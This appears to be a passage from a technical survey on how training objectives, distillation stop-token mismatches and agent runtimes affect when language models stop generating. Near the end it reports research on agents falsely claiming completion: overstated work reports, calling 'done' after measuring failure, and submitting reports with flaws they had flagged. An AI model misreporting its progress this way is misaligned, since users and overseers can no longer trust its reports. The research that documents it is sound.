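In a group with one 100-token answer and one 1,000-token answer, each token's advantage is multiplied by 1/1,100. The two stop tokens therefore have equal weight, and the long answer as a whole has ten times the weight of the short one.

### Penalties for overlong answers

DAPO also adjusts the rewards of overlong answers. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, use a penalty of their own that begins shortly before the length limit:

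$$R_{\text{overlong}} = \min\left(0,\ 0.3 \times \frac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{buffer}})-|y|}{L_{\text{buffer}}}\right).$$

The text models had a limit $L_{\max}$ of 32,768 tokens and a buffer of 4,096. An answer of up to 28,672 tokens loses nothing, one of 30,720 tokens loses 0.15, and one that reaches the limit loses 0.3. A right answer earns 1 and the required format adds 0.5, so a right answer in that format still scores about 1.2 just below the limit. An answer that is cut off at the limit before it meets either condition scores −0.3.

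Unlike the fixed penalty of the EOS trick, this penalty grows as an answer nears the length limit. Answers that finish inside the buffer still contain a stop token, and those that finish earlier score slightly higher, so training can compare answers that stop at different points before the cutoff.

### When a correction shortens answers

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) applies the clipping to whole answers instead of single tokens. Its ratio is the average change in probability per token,

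$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the answer. GSPO made training more stable for models that send each token through only some of their parameters. However, the exponent $1/|y_i|$ brings back the division by length when the training program calculates its update.

Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that GSPO's clipping makes this bias worse. If an answer's ratio moves outside the permitted range, GSPO drops all the answer's tokens from the update. The usual settings let the ratio rise further than it can fall, so GSPO drops more wrong answers than right ones. The remaining updates come mostly from right answers, for which dividing by length favours stopping early.

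In one study, researchers trained a Qwen model that processes images and text, changing only the objective between runs. Its answers got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. But when the researchers added harder maths problems to the training data, answers got longer under GSPO too, so the objective alone didn't determine whether length increased or decreased.

Their remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term by the answer's length, which cancels the division. The table shows how much weight each method gives the stop token of a 100-token answer relative to that of a 1,000-token answer, if both answers have the same advantage and neither has been clipped.

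| Method | Treatment of length | Relative weight of the short answer's stop token |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Divides by each answer's length | 10 |
| Dr. GRPO | Divides by a constant | 1 |
| DAPO | Divides by the group's total tokens | 1 within a group |
| GSPO | Divides by each answer's length | about 10 |
| LUSPO | Cancels GSPO's division | about 1 |

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with LUSPO wrote 11,014 tokens on average and scored 76.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American high-school math competition, compared with 6,757 tokens and 59.2% when trained with GSPO. LUSPO's advantage was smaller for the image model. GSPO raised that model's average score from 39.2% to 43.6% even as its answers got shorter, and LUSPO raised it to 45.6%.

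### An explanation based on PPO

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, also conclude that wrong answers drive length up and right answers drive it down, but they reach this conclusion from PPO's loss. With $V$ as the value model's prediction, PPO's smoothed version of the advantage is

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

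The setting $\lambda$ controls how far back a surprise at the end of an answer affects earlier tokens. At the common value of 0.95, a token 20 steps before the end gets 36% of the final surprise, and a token 100 steps before the end gets only 0.6%.

Let $D$ be the difference between the final reward and the value model's last prediction, and let $T$ be the number of tokens. Fatemi and colleagues show that when $\lambda$ is below 1, the average loss is proportional to

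$$-\frac{D}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

plus an error that depends on the value model. If $D$ is −0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.95, this term is about 0.1 for a 100-token answer and 0.01 for a 1,000-token one. A wrong answer therefore has a lower loss if it is longer. For a right answer the sign reverses, and a shorter answer has the lower loss. At $\lambda = 1$ the dependence on length disappears from this term, but errors in the value model's predictions add up over the whole answer and make training unstable.

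In one experiment, a small reasoning model was trained on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer received a reward of −0.5. Its responses grew longer as the loss fell. This correlation doesn't fully explain the growth, because training only changes the probabilities of sampled tokens and can't reduce the loss by swapping a finished answer for a longer one. The formula for the advantage $A_t$ suggests how training could still lengthen answers. When the final reward is lower than expected, the update strongly discourages the stop token and the few dozen tokens before it, but barely affects an earlier choice to keep going.

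For GRPO, Fatemi and colleagues dispute the explanation behind Dr. GRPO. They point out that a longer answer adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the length the sum is divided by. This is true of the answer's total weight, but the stop token is only one term, so its weight falls as the answer gets longer. Their proof holds the earlier tokens fixed and shows that a negative advantage makes the final stop token less likely. A negative advantage also makes every ordinary token in the answer less likely, which slightly favours stopping at those earlier positions. Without the division by length, these two effects cancel on average when stopping and continuing are equally bad.

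Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that answers grow longer because GRPO gives every token equal credit, whether or not it helped, and then scales that credit by length in its objective. In all these accounts, a longer answer during training needn't mean better reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the objective, while Fatemi and colleagues keep PPO with $\lambda$ below 1 and change the problems, adding a second phase of training on problems the model solves at least some of the time.

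For that phase they used only eight maths problems. The results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model were:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |

Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of the multiple-choice science questions in MMLU-STEM. On all three maths tests, accuracy fell by one to three points while answers shrank to about half their previous length or less.

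### Answers that keep growing

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model with checkable rewards. Base models start with short answers, so to encourage longer reasoning, the team summed the loss over all tokens in the first stage without dividing by answer length. They also raised the length limit in steps from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

As training went on, the model's responses kept getting longer even on simple questions that it got right at the first attempt. Tang and colleagues call this length inertia. In a test on a smaller model, doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely improved the reward.

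In one set of experiments, dividing each answer's loss by its length kept response length flat, and responses grew longer without the division. Liu, Chen and colleagues had found that responses grew less without it. Both results can be right, because the division weakens both the penalty on long wrong answers and the reinforcement of long right ones. If most long answers are wrong, it therefore encourages longer responses. If longer answers are right more often, as they may be when a base model first begins to write out its reasoning, it limits growth in length.

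The effect of dividing by length also depends on how much lengths vary within a group of answers to the same question. If the answers are all about the same length, the division changes little. Nohara and colleagues found that lengths within groups varied more than twice as much for one Qwen base model as for a model that had already learned to write long reasoning. When GRPO divided by length, the base model's wrong answers became much longer than its right ones and its training was unstable, while the other model trained stably.

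Neither version of the objective explains length inertia by itself. When every answer in a group is right, the advantages are zero, so training on an easy question doesn't directly change response length. Responses to easy questions probably grow because training on harder questions changes the network that produces the stopping probabilities for both.

A second kind of growth in the Ring-Zero experiments occurred because the reward didn't depend on whether the model stopped. The reward included a point for following a required format, and one version of the format required only tags around the reasoning. A response with a thousand tokens of garbage after the answer could therefore score as well as one that ended properly. Responses lengthened rapidly while the reward stayed flat, and Tang and colleagues found endless garbled text after the answers.

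The second version of the format gave credit only to responses that put tags around both the reasoning and the answer and then ended with EOS. The garbage disappeared. Checking that a response contains the right answer is therefore not enough to teach a model to stop after it.

To shorten the useful part as well, Tang and colleagues had the trained model write several solutions to each problem. They kept the shortest correct one and asked the model to remove its redundant steps. They then fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened solutions and resumed reinforcement learning, this time with division by length. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2% after the first stage to 88.1% after fine-tuning and 92.5% after the second round of reinforcement learning.

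### Answers that shrink to almost nothing

Fatemi and colleagues also trained their small reasoning model with GRPO on four unsolvable problems. PPO had lengthened the answers in this situation, but GRPO shortened them to under 80 tokens. Every answer was wrong, so the advantages were zero and only the KL penalty remained. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the answers shrank because shorter ones incur a smaller penalty. That can't be the whole explanation, because the unchanged starting model would have incurred no penalty.

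Responses can also shrink because of how developers organise training. Nohara and colleagues first had a small Qwen model answer 512 questions at a time, then updated the model on batches of 32 questions, so the last of the 16 updates used answers from an outdated version of the model. Its responses became shorter and its test scores fell. When they used each set of answers for a single update, responses grew and scores held steady.

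Training on concise right answers can cause a collapse as well. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, had Qwen models rewrite their own solutions more briefly. They kept a rewrite only if it was right, shorter than the original and ended naturally, then trained the model on it and repeated the process. With no other training signal, the results were:

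| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19.5% | 2.4% | 3,922 | 1,116 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.6% | 0.8% | 3,805 | 531 |

Every training example ended at a suitable point, after a verified answer. But each round required a rewrite shorter than the model's current solution, so the target length could keep falling. The model may also have learned to write briefly, as in the rewrites, without learning the reasoning that had produced the original solutions.

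Training on only the shortest answers doesn't always shorten a model's output. Nohara and colleagues tried a published method that samples 16 answers to each question and trains only on the eight shortest. In their runs, the model's answers were longer with the method than without it. They suggest that the method discarded long wrong answers, so training no longer discouraged them.

### Keeping the model from stopping

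Yin and colleagues' main method teaches a model to continue after a mistake. The model writes a solution, and a copy of the model that is given the correct solution predicts each next token of the same text. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. In earlier work the copy stayed fixed, but Yin and colleagues update it along with the model.

Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model gave EOS an average probability of 92.6% at the end of a set of wrong solutions from which the final EOS had been removed. After 200 training steps, it gave 26.3%. At points in the solutions where a check of earlier work had originally begun, the probability of the token that started the check, such as "Wait", rose from 30.1% to 77.0%.

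The updated copy showed a similar change. A wrong solution can still look finished, and before training this copy gave EOS a probability of 90.4% after one, even though the right solution was in its context.

Yin and colleagues trained a model in a mode that skips extended reasoning. Its accuracy over four sets of competition problems rose from 19.5% to 65.8%, and its average response length rose from 3,922 to 19,046 tokens. Much of this ability was already in the model. Before this training, it scored 62.1% with about 18,000 tokens in its ordinary reasoning mode.

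Budget forcing delays a model's stop without any training. In the 2025 paper *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues used it to keep a model from ending too early by adding a cue to continue until the response reached a chosen length. Yin and colleagues tested a similar method on models trained with the fixed copy. Whenever a response ended early, their program added "Wait" and resumed generation until the response reached exactly 16,384 tokens.

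| Model | Accuracy when it stopped by itself | Accuracy at 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.4% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.4% | 9.2% |

The responses averaged between 5,000 and 8,500 tokens before the models were prevented from stopping, and the extra tokens made almost no difference. Preventing a model from stopping gives it room to correct a mistake, but these models rarely did so.

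### When a later stop helps

Nohara and colleagues trained three small models on maths with length penalties of different strengths, which produced versions with a wide range of average lengths. One of the penalties, ALP, gives an answer $y$ the reward

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is right}\} - \beta\,|y|\max\left(a, \frac{1}{G}\right),$$

where $a$ is the share of the group's answers to that question that are right and $\beta$ sets the strength. With 16 answers per question, a token costs 16 times as much on a question that the model always solves as on one that it solves once.

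In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. One Qwen model scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME with about 6,600 tokens per answer, but 19.5% without a length penalty, when it used over 12,000. Code generation showed the same pattern. The decline remained when Nohara and colleagues doubled the limit to 64,000 tokens, so truncation during testing wasn't the cause.

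The most common answer among several samples kept getting more accurate with length, even where the accuracy of single answers had started to fall. Suppose a model is given ten questions. With short reasoning, it answers six of them correctly 95% of the time and never solves the other four. Its single answers are right 57% of the time, and its most common answer is right for 60% of the questions. With longer reasoning, it may solve eight of the questions, but each only 65% of the time. Single answers are then right 52% of the time, while the most common answer is right for 80% of the questions.

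Stopping later therefore helps more when a developer samples many answers and takes a vote than when they sample only one. It also helps more on hard problems. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the four maths tests, accuracy for two of the three models rose with length across almost the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for one and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the other.

The final version of the Ring-Zero model shows how quickly the benefit of longer answers can level off. Tang and colleagues trained it to work at three levels of effort, which a developer selects in the prompt. The low setting averaged 2,353 tokens per answer and solved 68.8% of the 2026 AIME. The medium setting averaged 8,085 tokens and solved 90.8%. The high setting averaged 20,817 tokens and solved 91.4%.

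## Distillation between models that stop with different tokens

Developers often train a small model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from answers the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token in them. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the first method to watching a chess grandmaster and the second to having a coach grade each of your moves. It also quotes results from Qwen's developers, who reached 74.4% on the 2024 AIME with on-policy distillation, using 1,800 GPU hours, and 67.6% with reinforcement learning, using 17,920 GPU hours.

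The teacher doesn't write anything during this training. The program runs the student's answer through the teacher and records the probability that the teacher gives to each token the student drew. The token's advantage is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ is the student. Training makes a token more probable if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less probable if the teacher gave it a lower one. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but here each token has its own.

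The formula compares the two models only on the exact token that the student sampled. If the teacher would have done the same thing with a different token, the student's token still gets a negative advantage.

### How a Qwen3 model lost its ability to stop

Yang and colleagues studied this problem with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and Qwen3-4B, a chat model, as the teacher. The student ends its output with the end-of-text token, while the teacher uses the end-of-turn token. They trained the student on maths problems for 200 steps, with 64 answers per step and a limit of 7,168 tokens per answer.

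Early in training, the student assigned a probability of about 0.8 to the end-of-text token at the end of its answers, and about $10^{-11}$ to the end-of-turn token. The teacher's stopping probability there was mainly on the end-of-turn token. The student's stop token therefore had a negative advantage, and training pushed its probability to nearly zero. Answers grew longer until many of them reached the length limit.

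The student had often solved the problem long before that. In one test answer, it reached the correct result after 1,094 tokens and then wrote another 7,098, mostly a "Final Answer" heading and the number 5, which appeared together 704 times.

A small example shows how the update works. Suppose a finished answer has only three possible next tokens, with these probabilities:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage if the student draws it |
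|---|---|---|---|
| End of text | 0.8 | 0.001 | −6.7 |
| End of turn | $10^{-11}$ | 0.9 | +25.2 |
| Another word | 0.2 | 0.099 | −0.7 |

Both models would probably stop here, the student with a probability of 0.8 and the teacher with 0.901. If the student draws token $y$, a simple update changes the score of each token $b$ by

$$\eta\, A_t\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{b = y\} - \pi_S(b)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.1$, drawing the end-of-text token lowers the student's stopping probability from 0.80 to 0.75. Drawing another word raises it to 0.82, but that happens only one time in five, so the average after one update is 0.77.

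The stopping probability keeps falling until the end-of-text token and the other word have the same advantage, at about 1%. The ratio between these two tokens is then 1 to 99, the same as the teacher's. The student has matched the teacher on the tokens it can produce, but the teacher put 90% of its probability on a token that the student almost never produces.

The end-of-turn token has a huge positive advantage, but this has no effect unless the student samples the token. Yang and colleagues' whole training run contained at most 92 million tokens. At a probability of $10^{-11}$ per token, the student had less than a one in a thousand chance of sampling the end-of-turn token even once.

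Comparing the models on every token in the vocabulary would not solve this, because the average push on each token would still be proportional to the student's probability for it. Yang and colleagues didn't test that version. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested an approximation of it that compares the models on 16 top tokens at each position. With the same student and a larger Qwen3 teacher, the share of answers that reached the limit rose from 14% to 100% over 200 steps.

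### Four ways to reconcile the stop tokens

Yang and colleagues compared four corrections on their Qwen3 pair. The third column of the table shows each correction applied to the example above, and the last column shows its result in their experiment.

| Correction | What it changes | Advantage of end of text in the example | Effect on answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the end-of-turn token to the stop set | The generating program | −6.7 | Almost none |
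| Move all the teacher's stopping probability to the end-of-text token | The teacher's probabilities | +0.12 | Stays much closer to the teacher's |
| Count both tokens as one action, STOP | The training signal for both models | +0.12 | Stays much closer to the teacher's |
| Move the teacher's stopping probability and bar the student from other stop tokens | The teacher's probabilities and the student's options | +0.12 | Stays much closer to the teacher's |

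Adding a token to the stop set only affects what the program does when the student samples that token. The student almost never samples the end-of-turn token, so adding it changes almost nothing. The end-of-text token still has a negative advantage.

Counting both tokens as STOP changes the advantage, which now compares the models' total stopping probabilities. In the example, these are 0.8 for the student and 0.901 for the teacher. When the student stops, the advantage is $\log(0.901/0.8)$, or about 0.12, so training makes stopping slightly more probable. Each stop token's share of the update is proportional to the student's current probability for that token. Nearly all of the update therefore goes to the end-of-text token, so the student can learn when the teacher stops without learning which token the teacher uses.

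Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the mismatch caused the failure in their own pair of models. With ordinary on-policy distillation, 95% of training answers reached the 4,096-token limit. That share fell to 25% both when they matched the stop tokens and when they left stop tokens out of the update. On test problems, average length fell from 7,234 tokens to 3,939 with matching and 3,761 with stop tokens left out.

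Another experiment tested whether any persistent mismatch would do the same damage. Starting from the corrected setup, it assigned one ordinary token, such as "The" or "So", a very low teacher probability every time the student drew it. The student wrote something else instead and lost only a little accuracy. Losing all usable stop tokens does more damage because the student then can't end its output, whereas it can usually begin a sentence with another word.

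Developers could easily miss this failure if they only track how well the two models agree. Zhang and colleagues found that the tokens in both models' top 16 held 0.988 of the teacher's probability in the failed run and 0.989 in the corrected one. Once a student has started repeating itself, the teacher often gives the next repetition a high probability too. The teacher was also more likely to loop when Zhang and colleagues had it continue such a text.

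Accuracy scores can also hide the problem. Yang and colleagues found that scores could improve even as answers ran to the length limit, because the student often gave a correct answer before it began to repeat itself. The result depended partly on the grading program. One program searched only the last 300 characters for an answer, so it penalised long endings more heavily.

In an earlier paper, *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had already identified part of the problem. They pointed out that models may use different special tokens for the same purpose, and excluded the problematic ones from training. This raised the average score on five maths tests from 36.4% to 40.7%. The excluded tokens weren't only stop tokens, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better stopping.

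### Identical stop sets, different preferences

A developer could suspect a mismatch from Qwen3's configuration files, which list one stop token for the base model and two for the chat model. Gemma 3's files don't show a mismatch, because they list the same two stop tokens for both models. But when Yang and colleagues measured the probabilities at the end of the student's answers, the 4-billion-parameter base model favoured the end-of-sequence token and the chat model favoured the end-of-turn token.

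Ordinary distillation from the Gemma chat model to the base model caused the same collapse in stopping probability. When Yang and colleagues counted both tokens as STOP, the student learned to stop reliably again and kept its usual stop token. Developers therefore have to compare the declared stop sets and also measure each stop token's probability where answers end to detect a mismatch.

The correction also helped a Llama 3.2 pair, in which the base model stopped with the end-of-text token and the chat model with the end-of-turn token. Recovery was slower for Gemma and Llama than for Qwen3, and the Llama student's answers remained noticeably longer than its teacher's. Gemma's maths scores changed only modestly, and Llama's stayed near zero with or without the correction.

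In all three families, the corrected student's answers grew at first and then became shorter. Yang and colleagues suggest that this happens because on-policy distillation usually judges each token only by the immediate difference between the models. An update that considered the whole answer would use

$$A_t^* = A_t - V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $V(s_{t+1})$ is the total disagreement expected over the rest of the answer, measured as a KL divergence. It is zero after a stop token, since no more tokens follow.

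Suppose the student stops with a probability of 0.3, and continuing leads to 2 nats of later disagreement. Counting that disagreement would add $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 2 = 0.42$ to the average upward push on the stop token's score. The usual update omits this push, so it favours stopping less than the full update would. It may still raise the stopping probability. The omitted push shrinks as the student becomes more like the teacher, which would fit the later recovery. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that counting future disagreement is mathematically more correct, but found that it brought no practical improvement.

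### How the preferred stop token changes during training

K2-Horizon-7B is an open model whose developers released versions from different stages of its training. According to MBZUAI-IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, this lets researchers study how the model changes during training. The declared stop set is the same in every version, so Yang and colleagues could track the model's preference between its two stop tokens.

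After pretraining, the model favoured the end-of-text token. Most of the shift to the end-of-turn token came during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the model's preference was close to the final version's.

Yang and colleagues then used the final model as the teacher and each earlier version as a student. The students from midtraining and supervised fine-tuning already assigned substantial probability to the end-of-turn token. Their stopping behaviour stayed stable without correction, and counting both tokens as STOP made little difference.

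The pretrained student, like the Qwen3 student, was more likely to stop with the end-of-text token, but it sometimes sampled the end-of-turn token. When it did, the teacher's higher probability for that token gave it a positive advantage, and the student gradually learned to use it. A mismatch is therefore most harmful when the student has almost no chance of producing the teacher's stop token.

Learning the teacher's token didn't permanently solve the problem. The pretrained student's answers first grew, then fluctuated around a higher length, and later grew again until almost all reached the limit. By then, the probabilities of both stop tokens had fallen to nearly zero. The same late growth occurred, more gradually, when Yang and colleagues counted both tokens as STOP from the beginning, so the mismatch can't explain it. They don't identify the cause.

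The runs with the two later students lasted 200 steps, half as long as those with the pretrained student, so they don't rule out similar growth later in training.

### When the teacher would have kept writing

A teacher may also give the student's stop token a low probability because it would not have stopped there with any token. Chen, Yao and Kong (2026), in *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?*, studied two Qwen3 chat models and added up the probabilities of both stop tokens. At 47 points where the student had ended an answer, the median probability of stopping was 0.991 for the student and 0.002 for the teacher. The teacher did end its own answers, but they were longer, averaging 2,440 tokens.

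After 16 updates, 43 of the student's 64 test answers reached the length limit, compared with 3 before training. Leaving the final stop token out of the update reduced the number only to 34, because the student still learned from the remaining tokens to write like a teacher that continues for longer.

Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the stop token directly wherever the student ended an answer. The median stopping probability at those points stayed above 0.999 over the last 25 updates. But the number of test answers that reached the limit rose from 0 of 128 at step 25 to 27 at step 50, because the student no longer reliably reached a suitable ending, although it would still stop at one.

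Switching to a teacher that gave these endings a median stopping probability of 0.967 worked better, but had a cost. After 100 steps, the results on 256 problems were:

| Model | Answers that reached the limit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 8 | 120 |
| Trained with the original teacher | 59 | 132 |
| Trained with the teacher that stops sooner | 21 | 119 |

The second teacher was also weaker at maths, so the experiment doesn't show whether the student needed longer answers to improve. Chen and colleagues' training loss still treated the two stop tokens as different actions, so the token mismatch may also have contributed to the failure.

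He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleOPD*, had a similar problem with a teacher that can reason for more than 100,000 tokens. Leaving stop tokens out of the update helped at first, but truncation later rose sharply. Adding a KL penalty for moving away from the student's starting model reduced truncation to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues tried a penalty with the same numerical setting and saw no effect, perhaps because their distillation loss was much larger per token.

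Repetition can also drive the growth. In *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), answers stayed stable for a while, then within about 30 training steps nearly all of them began to reach the limit. Repeated text was easy for the teacher to predict, so its tokens had larger advantages than other tokens. Once repetition became common, these advantages made it more common still. Luo and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising drift from a reference model and mixing complete solutions into the training data. The late growth in K2-Horizon looks similar, but Yang and colleagues don't claim it has the same cause.

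All of Yang and colleagues' experiments used maths problems with a single reply, where any stop token ends the answer. In a model that uses tools, stop tokens can have different functions. Llama 3.1, for example, uses an end-of-message token to pause for a tool's result and an end-of-turn token to end its turn. Counting both as STOP would give a student the same credit for pausing as for ending its turn.

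## Agents that stop too early or too late

When a model answers a maths problem in a single reply, a badly placed stop token spoils only that reply. An agent works through many replies. Each tool call ends a reply, and the agent runtime (the program that runs the agent) then calls the model again with the result.

A model may emit fifty stop tokens during one coding task, but only the last should end the work. Since some models end tool calls and final answers with the same token, the runtime often has to check the text to decide whether to continue. If the text contains a tool call, the run continues. Otherwise, many runtimes treat the task as finished, even if the model wrote "Next, I'll fix the bug".

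### How runtimes decide that a task is over

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined seventeen widely used frameworks for building agents and found that in thirteen, the decision to stop depends on something the model generates. The frameworks are not a random sample, so the proportion may differ among other frameworks.

| What normally ends the run | Frameworks |
|---|---|
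| A message without tool calls | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph's ready-made agent, LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
| A call to a completion tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT |
| A fixed phrase in the text | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| A signal from the model, form undocumented | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| A condition or limit in the runtime | LlamaIndex, Dify, Semantic Kernel |
| Unclear from the documentation | CrewAI |

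Under the first rule, any plain-text message can end the run. A completion tool prevents that, but the model can still call it too soon. Many frameworks add a step limit, which is 20 by default in Vercel's. Like truncation, a step limit prevents endless runs but doesn't show whether the work is complete.

Wang and colleagues also read the source code of five runtimes used in products. One of them, the coding agent OpenHands, marks a run as "finished" when the model sends text without a tool call. It has a separate status for stuck runs, but an agent that stops calling tools halfway through a task is still marked "finished".

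Developers' documentation describes these rules more clearly than it describes when a model should end its turn. In an early version of its Model Spec, a guide to how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) gave each assistant message an "end_turn" field to show whether the assistant "would like to stop taking actions and yield control". According to the 2026 documentation for OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent kits, as quoted by Wang and colleagues, a run continues until the model produces output with no tool calls. This explains how the runtime will treat such an output, but not when the model should produce one. In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to state the expected outcome and the criteria for success in the prompt, which leaves the developer to define "finished".

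### Runs that end too soon

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways an agent can fail to control its own run. It can stop before the task is complete, continue after it is complete, or repeat earlier steps without a reason.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded an example of an agent stopping too early in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They tested eight combinations of model and runtime on 100 research tasks based on published papers. The agents had to work from a first hypothesis to a final report without human help, which took 92 steps on average. One run with Qwen3.7-Max ended after four turns and about 65 seconds. The model wrote a hypothesis, then announced that it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction. It had written no code, and the run scored zero. The logged stop reason was "end_turn".

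Stopping there would have been reasonable in a conversation, where the user could have replied "go on", but nobody was there to reply. The same model made a similar mistake when it started a forecasting job in the background. It promised to check the results once they were ready and asked what the user would like it to focus on next. The turn ended, the runtime killed the job, and the agent never saved a result. Fei and colleagues conclude that the model had mistaken an unattended run for a chat, which would also explain the first case.

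All the runs had time and token limits, so Fei and colleagues can't rule out that pressure from these limits caused some early endings. That seems unlikely for a run that lasted 65 seconds. Giving up early was also fairly rare, and together with two other kinds of failure to change a plan, it made up about 3% of the failures they counted.

Much more often, an agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and submitted the work anyway. This happened in 82.5% of the runs, according to an AI judge that Fei and colleagues had checked against human experts. In one case, an agent reported that a simple forecasting model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review, the agent called this result uninterpretable because the network had almost certainly failed to train. But it didn't retrain the network or remove the claim from the start of its abstract. Such runs also end too soon, even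 though the report looks complete.

An agent can also stop just after measuring that it has failed. Wang and colleagues describe a run from τ²-bench, which tests agents on customer-service problems. In this version, the agent had no customer to talk to and ended the task by calling a tool named "done". The task required a mobile data speed of at least 200 Mbps. The agent measured 27.5 Mbps but then called "done", and the runtime stopped.

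In the same version of the test, GPT-4.1 ended 63 of 114 telecom tasks with this call and a score of zero, and GPT-5.5 did so on 30. Wang and colleagues caution that a zero score doesn't prove the model was falsely claiming success. A model might call "done" because it has nothing left to try, and the two cases look the same in a runtime with only one exit.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the actual state of the system. One test was AppWorld, in which agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agent designs that signal completion explicitly, the agent had signalled that it was done in 75.8% of failures. The rate was higher on easier tasks, where agents looked around briefly, often without changing anything, then claimed to have finished.

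An agent's false claim can rest on real but incomplete evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) analyses misleading claims that coding agents made about their work. In 235 of these claims (69.3%), the agent overstated how far the task had succeeded, most often by presenting unfinished requirements as finished. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded a branch and reported "Done". It had uploaded the branch to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted to update had not changed.

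### Reporting progress at each stage

A runtime could prevent some of these endings if the model accurately reported its progress. To test this, Wang and colleagues added an instruction to τ²-bench, this time with a simulated customer, telling the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags. The tags meant that the agent was still gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task.

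They worked out the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state. Before the first change, the state is the same whether the agent is gathering information or ready to act, so they counted either tag as correct. Of eleven models that attempted all the telecom tasks, four usually left the tag out. The table shows how often five of the others gave the correct tag.

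| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped all its replies in a data format that the original scoring program couldn't read, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about a third of its replies. The table gives their scores with the wrapping removed. Under the original scoring, GPT-6 Astra got zero at every stage, so a runtime that depended on the tags couldn't have used any of its replies.

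The older OpenAI models did badly mid-task, mostly because their tags were out of date. Among the five models whose weakest stage was mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags gave a stage the task had already passed. A runtime that stops only on "completed" would have correctly continued in those cases. The remaining 10–18% marked the task as completed too early, so the runtime would have stopped before the task was finished.

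GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes mid-task but recognised fewer than half of the completed tasks. On the 106 tasks that counted, Claude Opus 5 was also more accurate mid-task (94.7%) than after completion (63.6%). All the wrong tags that these two models and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave after completion were for an earlier stage.

This reluctance may be partly reasonable. All 65 of GPT-6 Astra's correct completion tags came after the customer had written something like "thanks" or "it works now". It never used the tag in the 42 cases without such a message, or in the 18 where the correct outcome was a transfer to a human employee. A careful technician might also wait for the customer to confirm a repair, although the benchmark counts the task as already complete. Wang and colleagues found the confirmations with a keyword search, and they don't claim that caution explains the pattern.

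Real conversations differ in many ways from one stage to the next, so the researchers also built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks. In one, the agent has moved a meeting but still has to notify the participants. The model receives a fixed history up to that point, and its reply should report that work remains. Six of the seven models in the main comparison gave the correct report much more often at the end of a task than earlier, with gaps of 29 to 89 percentage points. In most of the earlier errors, the model left out the report or made a tool call instead. Stating the true stage in the model's context generally didn't close the gap, so not knowing the stage can't fully explain it.

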